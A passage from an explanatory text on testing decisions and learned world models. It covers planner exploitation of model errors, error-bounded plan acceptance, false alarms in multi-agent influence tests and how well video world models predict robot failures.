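People may also treat a trial as an exception and leave their expectations about future policy unchanged. In *Modest Policy Interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) distinguish two kinds of effect that a central bank's policy change can have. Direct effects occur while people's beliefs about how the bank conducts policy stay the same. Expectations-formation effects occur when the change alters those beliefs, as in the Lucas critique. Leeper and Zha call an intervention modest if it doesn't shift beliefs significantly. In their model of US monetary policy, many interventions that the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, and a linear model can forecast their effects reliably. Harrison (2014) applies the same standard to announcements about future interest rates, and argues that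 the estimated effects are reliable only if the announcement is unlikely to change people's beliefs about how the bank will conduct policy.

A brief random change in interest rates would be modest, so using it to predict the effect of a lasting change would give the wrong answer. In the earlier investment example, the bank would find that investment falls by 1 per point, however often it repeated the test, whereas a lasting rise reduces investment by 4 per point. Likewise, a lender can use small, temporary changes in weight to predict the effects of similar changes, but not how applicants will respond once they know that phone records will determine their credit for years.

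### Traffic that doesn't react

Engineers can test self-driving software by replaying recorded traffic around a simulated car. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the simulated car does. Suppose the simulated car slows from 15 to 10 meters per second with another car 20 meters behind. The original car kept its speed in the recording, so the follower keeps its speed too and hits the simulated car after four seconds. A real driver would probably have braked. The replay can also hide a danger. If a recorded driver slowed to let the original car merge, the gap will open for the simulated car even if it approaches in a way that would have made a real driver speed up.

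A replay is most reliable while the tested car stays close to the recorded car's path and speed. Beyond that, the test needs simulated drivers who react, and the model of their reactions is itself a world model that somebody has to check. Old logs provide little evidence of how drivers would react to maneuvers that the recorded car never made. Many drivers can also react at once. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation system that predicts the fastest route after a concert. So many drivers then take that route that it becomes congested, which a replay of last week's travel times would not show.

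### When the other agents are learning too

A test for reactions can also detect a reaction where none exists. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study transfer entropy, which measures how much one agent's past actions help predict another's next action beyond what the other's own past does. The usual significance test shuffles the first agent's actions in time and checks whether the original order predicts better than the shuffled ones. They applied this test to pairs of agents from separate runs, which had never interacted. The test was meant to have a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, but it detected an influence in 100 percent of pairs in one game and 99.95 percent in another.

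The agents explored a lot early in training and less later, so their habits drifted over the same period. For example, suppose two unconnected agents each choose action A half the time in the first half of training and 90 percent of the time in the second. Each chooses A 70 percent of the time overall, so we would expect unrelated choices to coincide on A in 49 percent of rounds. They coincide in 53 percent, the average of 25 percent in the first half and 81 percent in the second. Shuffling only within each half preserves this excess, but shuffling the whole run removes it, which makes the original record look like evidence that the agents influence each other.

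Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend shuffling within short blocks of training time. They compare this with discarding the early, exploratory part of training and with adding training time to the prediction as a condition:

| Method | False alarms, social dilemma | False alarms, coordination game | False alarms, dilemma with four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 5.50% | 9.80% |
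| Discard early training | 3.05% | 11.8% | 8.20% |
| Condition on training time | 5.05% | 8.55% | 20.25% |

No method stayed close to 5 percent when four agents learned together. In the simpler social dilemma, the block method detected 82.5 percent of artificial links of a certain strength, compared with 58 percent for conditioning on training time. The block method is less sensitive to influences that build up slowly, because shuffling within a block preserves slow trends whatever their cause.

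A tester who controls one of the agents can avoid the problem by adding random noise to that agent's actions, as with the noise added to a classifier's predictions. The tester can then see how the other agent currently responds. If the other agent is still learning, its response may later change, even if its goal stays the same.

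## Learned world models in robots and software agents

A traffic simulation needs a model of how other drivers react, and engineers increasingly train such models on recordings instead of writing them by hand. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists uses of learned world models in robot navigation, manipulation, driving and web browsing. The models predict video, text or a compressed internal state. Some agents simulate several courses of action before each step, take the first action of the best one and plan again, much like predictive controllers in factories. Others train their policy on simulated experience, as DreamerV3 does. Some recent systems also keep updating the model during use, so the policy affects the data the model learns from.

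### Why planning finds the model's errors

A planner picks the plan with the best predicted result, so it favors plans whose results the model overestimates. Suppose 100 plans are equally good and the model's error on each is random, with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best then appears about 2.5 better than it is, on average. With 1,000 plans the overestimate is 3.2, so it grows as the planner searches more plans.

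*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of this problem, which researchers call model exploitation. Let J be a policy's true expected reward and Ĵ the reward that the model predicts. The model is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π', with

J(π) > J(π') and Ĵ(π') > Ĵ(π).

For example, suppose the operator of the tank from the first section wants to minimize the variance of x plus three times the variance of the action, and the noise has variance 1.

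| Gain k | Cost predicted by the wrong model | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| 0.3 | 2.49 | 6.68 |

The model predicts the cost exactly at the gain already in use. But a planner that searches all gains with this model chooses about 0.3, which doubles the true cost.

The paper's main theorem covers systems with finitely many situations and actions, and assumes that the set of policies includes some policy and every small variation of it. A wrong model is then exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly, or unless J or Ĵ is the same for every policy. The proof compares the direction in which a small change of policy raises J with the direction that raises Ĵ. If the directions differ anywhere in the set, some small step raises one value and lowers the other, which gives the pair π and π'. If they agree throughout a small region, they must agree for all policies, because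 both values are ratios of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, and so the two rankings are identical.

Restricting the planner to nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because the theorem applies to those as well. A wrong model may still rank a short list of candidates correctly, such as three controllers, but the paper found no simple condition that guarantees this. The theorem also doesn't show how much an exploitable model hurts performance. The two policies it proves to exist may differ by a negligible amount, and a given planner may never choose the worse one.

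### How far ahead a planner can look

To measure exploitation by its size, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* ignores disagreements in which either preference is ε or smaller. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Let δ be the model's largest transition error, meaning the largest difference between the true and predicted probability of any set of next situations, over all situations and actions. If a planner discounts each later step by a factor γ, its effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.9 gives ten steps. No disagreement larger than ε can occur if the effective horizon is at most

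H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1, the value of one perfect step, the safe horizons are:

| Largest transition error δ | Safe horizon in steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 33 |
| 0.0001 | 101 |

A model a hundred times as accurate therefore allows a planner to look only about ten times as far ahead.

Longer planning horizons are not safe in general, as a system with two situations shows. The first situation gives a reward of 1 per step. The second gives no reward, and the system can never leave it. One action is harmless, and the other leads to the second situation with probability 0.01. The model swaps the effects of the two actions. At a horizon of 11, the harmless action is worth 11 and the risky one 10, so a planner that relies on the model loses exactly 1. At a horizon of 100, it loses about 50.

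The formula requires δ for every action in every situation, which closed-loop data can't provide.

### A failed plan with two possible causes

When a plan turns out badly, either the planner or the model may need work. Zhu and colleagues separate the two by asking what the same planner would have achieved with a perfect model:

total loss = (best possible reward − reward with a perfect model) + (reward with a perfect model − actual reward).

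The first part measures the planner's own weakness, and the second measures the effect of the model. The second part can be negative because a wrong model sometimes steers a weak planner toward a good action by chance.

They then construct a family of worlds in which no amount of ordinary use reveals the two parts. An agent chooses once among three actions. Each leads either to a good situation, which gives a reward of 1, or to a bad one, which gives 0. Action 0 always leads to the bad situation and action 2 always leads to the good one. Action 1 leads to the good situation with probability 1 − λ, where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The learned model predicts that all three actions lead to the bad situation. The planner considers only actions 0 and 1, and picks action 0 if their predicted rewards are equal.

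With this model they do look equal, so the agent always takes action 0 and gets nothing. It could have had 1.

| λ | Success rate of action 1 | Reward with a perfect model | Loss due to the planner | Loss due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every row of the agent's record shows action 0, the bad situation and no reward. The model predicted all of this correctly, so it is self-confirming, and a betting test like the one for the glucose simulator would gain no evidence against it. Even with a million such episodes, an analyst estimating the planner's share of the loss can't guarantee an average error below 0.5 in every world, which is no better than the guarantee from always answering 0.5. Zhu and colleagues prove that the same holds if the planner estimates each action's value from a limited number of random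 simulations.

Someone has to try the unused action to learn how often it succeeds, just as someone has to run an idle motor to find a dormant fault. A hundred trials of action 1 would usually be enough to estimate its success rate to within ten percentage points.

Inspecting the model wouldn't help, because the theorem holds even when the analyst can see the whole model and the planner's rule. The same limit applies to what an observer can learn from an agent's behavior. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Richens and co-workers that an agent able to achieve many different multi-step goals must know how its environment works, and that others can recover this knowledge. Suppose an agent can choose between a reward that depends on action 1 succeeding and a lottery ticket with a 30 percent chance of the same reward. Its choice shows whether its model puts the success rate above 30 percent,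 but the model's estimate may be wrong.

### Accepting a plan only if the gain exceeds the error

Since ordinary use may never reveal whether the model is right, Zhu and colleagues ask a narrower question: is there enough evidence that one proposed policy is better than the present one? For any policy π, they prove that the model's prediction of its total reward is wrong by at most e(π). This is the sum over all steps of the average of

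reward error + (range of predicted future rewards) × (transition error).

The average covers the situations and actions that π would really produce. It follows that

true gain ≥ predicted gain − e(new policy) − e(present policy).

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model predicts them correctly, and its transition error is at most 0.01 everywhere. Over ten steps, e is then at most 0.45, so a new policy with a predicted gain above 0.9 is certain to be an improvement. Over 100 steps, the same guarantee would require a predicted gain above 99, when the largest possible gain is 100.

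An operator can estimate e for the current policy from ordinary records, but estimating it for the new policy requires probes or outside knowledge of how wrong the model can be.

In practice, the method accepts a new policy only if

S − B − ξ > 0,

where S is the gain estimated from simulations, B is a bound on the model's error in predicting the gain, and ξ allows for the limited number of simulations. If S is larger than ξ but B is too large, the method collects more real data about that comparison. To set B, the operator takes past comparisons whose true gains are known and finds a level that the model's errors rarely exceeded. In the simplest version, with 99 comparisons and a permitted failure rate α of 10 percent, B is the 90th smallest error.

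The guarantee limits the share of all proposals that are both harmful and accepted to α. If α is 5 percent and the method accepts one proposal in ten, up to half of the accepted ones could be harmful. The guarantee also requires new proposals to be statistically similar to the old ones. This condition can fail when an updated planner starts to propose new kinds of plans, which is when the operator most needs the guarantee.

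Zhu and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds with 16 situations and four actions. Accepting every plan with a predicted gain did harm in 5.1 percent of 11,520 cases, and their rule reduced this to 0.3 percent. In 400 pairs of worlds that differed only in an untried action, the record alone identified the cause of the loss 50.25 percent of the time, no better than chance. Enough trials of that action raised this to 100 percent.

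They also show that one audit of the model can be reused for many later decisions. In a system with eight combinations of situation and action, a single audit used 664 real trials to cover 200 comparisons, while auditing each comparison separately would have taken 350,400 trials. Such an audit has to sample every combination, so it isn't feasible for a robot that sees through a camera.

### A world model that corrects software commands

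The largest experiment in *Dual-Frontier* uses software agents. An agent built on the language model Llama-3.1-8B receives a request and writes a command to a software tool. A second language model, Qwen-AgentWorld, serves as the world model. It proposes a revised command and predicts the consequences, and a rule determines which command to send. The experiment uses a fifth of the requests in each of three benchmarks to set the error bound and the rest to test the rule. The table gives the percentage of commands that were completely correct.

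| Rule | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 69.1 | 65.0 | 56.3 | 63.5 |
| Always accept the revision | 22.5 | 66.7 | 63.2 | 50.8 |
| Accept if the predicted gain is positive | 65.4 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 84.6 |
| Accept if the gain exceeds both error bounds | 78.1 | 98.6 | 98.1 | 91.6 |

Most of the improvement over blindly trusting the world model comes from checking whether it predicts any gain. The error bounds matter most on BFCL v4, where an agent that followed every predicted gain did slightly worse than one with no world model.

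These figures contradict each other. All the rules supposedly choose between the same two commands, the agent's own and a revision. A rival rule, which accepts a revision when the world model is confident, accepted 99.6 percent of revisions on API-Bank. Its success rate should therefore be within 0.4 points of the 66.7 percent for accepting every revision, but the paper reports 88.6 percent. The main rule's figures on BFCL v4 are also inconsistent. It kept the agent's own command for 44.4 percent of requests, and only 22.5 percent of revisions were correct, so it couldn't have succeeded more than 66.9 percent of the time, but the paper reports 78.1 percent. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the experiment is weak evidence for how much the main rule helps, though the theorems don't depend on the experiment.

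### Robot policies tested inside generated video

Testing a robot policy on a physical robot takes many hours of supervised work. A world model can reduce this work by generating the images the robot's camera would capture. The policy chooses an action based on a generated image, the world model generates the next image based on that action, and this repeats until the task ends.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared generated trials with trials on physical robots to find out whether such tests agree with reality. Its benchmark contains 2,989 recordings across eight tasks, about half from human operators and half from robot policies that sometimes failed. People rated generated trials from 0 to 3. A trial had to reach the same outcome as the real one to score 2 or more, and also look right to score 3.

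Some common measures of video quality correlated negatively with the human ratings. The correlation for background steadiness was −0.45, because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly steady background whatever the robot does. Small errors also build up, since each image is generated from the one before. Several models made convincing videos for a few seconds, but then the camera position or the identities of objects became inconsistent.

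In a further test with four tasks, including putting a banana in a basket and folding paper boxes, the competing world models often overestimated how well policies did on the physical robot. Their videos looked plausible but didn't show the consequences of poor actions. GigaWorld-1, the group's own model, came closer to the real success rates, but Ma and colleagues say that optimism about failures that depend on contact, such as a slipping grasp, remains an unsolved problem.

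*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests two reasons for such optimism. Human demonstrations mostly show successes, so a model trained on them gets little data on what happens after a mistake. Training also usually gives every part of the image equal weight, although the outcome may depend on a few pixels where the gripper meets the object.

A world model that overestimates success can still rank policies correctly. Suppose it predicts success in half of the cases where a policy would actually fail. A policy with a true success rate of 40 percent would then appear to succeed 70 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 80 percent would appear to succeed 90 percent of the time. A developer who only needs the better policy would choose correctly, but one who needs 70 percent reliability could approve the first policy, which actually fails 60 percent of the time.

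### Right ranking, wrong failures

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether world models reproduce the way policies fail. The benchmark includes a physical humanoid robot, but the results below come from conventional simulators, which stand in for reality. In the main test, five policies attempt 20 two-armed tasks, 50 times each, in the simulator and in each of seven world models. Repeating the simulator runs shows how much of any disagreement between the simulator and a world model is due to chance.

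For each task, the evaluation measures how well the policies' success rates in the simulator correlate with those in the world model. It also measures this correlation for how often each policy fails at each stage, such as grasping or placing an object, and then averages the correlations over tasks.

| | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failure stages |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, second run | 0.94 | 0.90 |
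| DW05 (best world model on success) | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| GE-Sim | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| DreamDojo | −0.31 | −0.12 |

DW05 helps somewhat in ranking policies but hardly at all in finding where they fail. No world model's correlation for failure stages exceeded 0.10, which is about what unrelated numbers could produce. In a task that required arranging blocks by size, the policy failed to grasp the small block in 66 percent of attempts in the simulator. DreamDojo predicted this failure in only 6 percent of attempts and a failure to place a block in 46 percent, so a developer relying on it would work on placing instead of grasping.

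The errors can also make a policy look worse than it is. In another simulator, three policies failed to grasp a can of soup in 18 to 36 percent of attempts, while DreamDojo predicted failure in 98 to 100 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for small scene changes that make a policy fail. For instance, moving a cup by four centimeters reduced one policy's success from 100 percent to 0. They chose 60 pairs of neighboring scenes in which success differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured success rates in the simulator again with new random seeds. The second measurement matters because, when a pair is chosen for a large difference, part of that difference may be due to luck.

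The best world models identified the harder scene 68.5 percent of the time when an object's position shifted, 59 percent when it was rotated, and 75.8 percent when its size changed. Rerunning the simulator identified the harder scene at least 95 percent of the time. In 95 percent of comparisons, the world models underestimated how much a policy's success changed. When a bottle was turned by another 20 degrees, one policy's success fell from 100 percent to 0. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 points. A policy tested inside these models would seem much less sensitive to its surroundings than it is.

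### Learning from one's own mistakes

The choice of training data affects how often a planner meets errors like these. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, the 2025 study mentioned in the first section, found that agents that collected their own data did better across 31 simulated environments than agents trained passively on recorded data. A passive agent can do worse even with the same data, because those data corrected the mistakes of the agent that collected them. The passive agent's policy turns out slightly different and leads it into situations that the recording doesn't cover. Its model can be wrong in those situations, and it gets no new data to correct it.

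The passive agents regained most of the lost performance after collecting a limited amount of data themselves. Adding exploratory data to the recordings also helped, which is a reason not to train robots on expert demonstrations alone.

Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea to generated video. They add a policy's own successes and failures to the demonstrations, and train the world model on long sequences that the model generates piece by piece. Each sequence starts from a real recorded image, and each later piece continues from the last image the model generated, which is imperfect. A second network, the critic, compares each generated sequence with the real recording of the same actions, using features that reflect how the scene changes rather than individual pixels. The world model learns to reduce the difference.

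In a simulator, this raised the probability that the model ranks a successful sequence of actions above a failed one from 71 to 85 percent. The average error in an object's predicted position fell from 9.0 to 5.5 pixels, in images 256 pixels wide. On four tasks with a physical robot, policies trained inside the improved model succeeded 20 percentage points more often than the policy they started from, compared with a gain of 8 points for training inside the original model.
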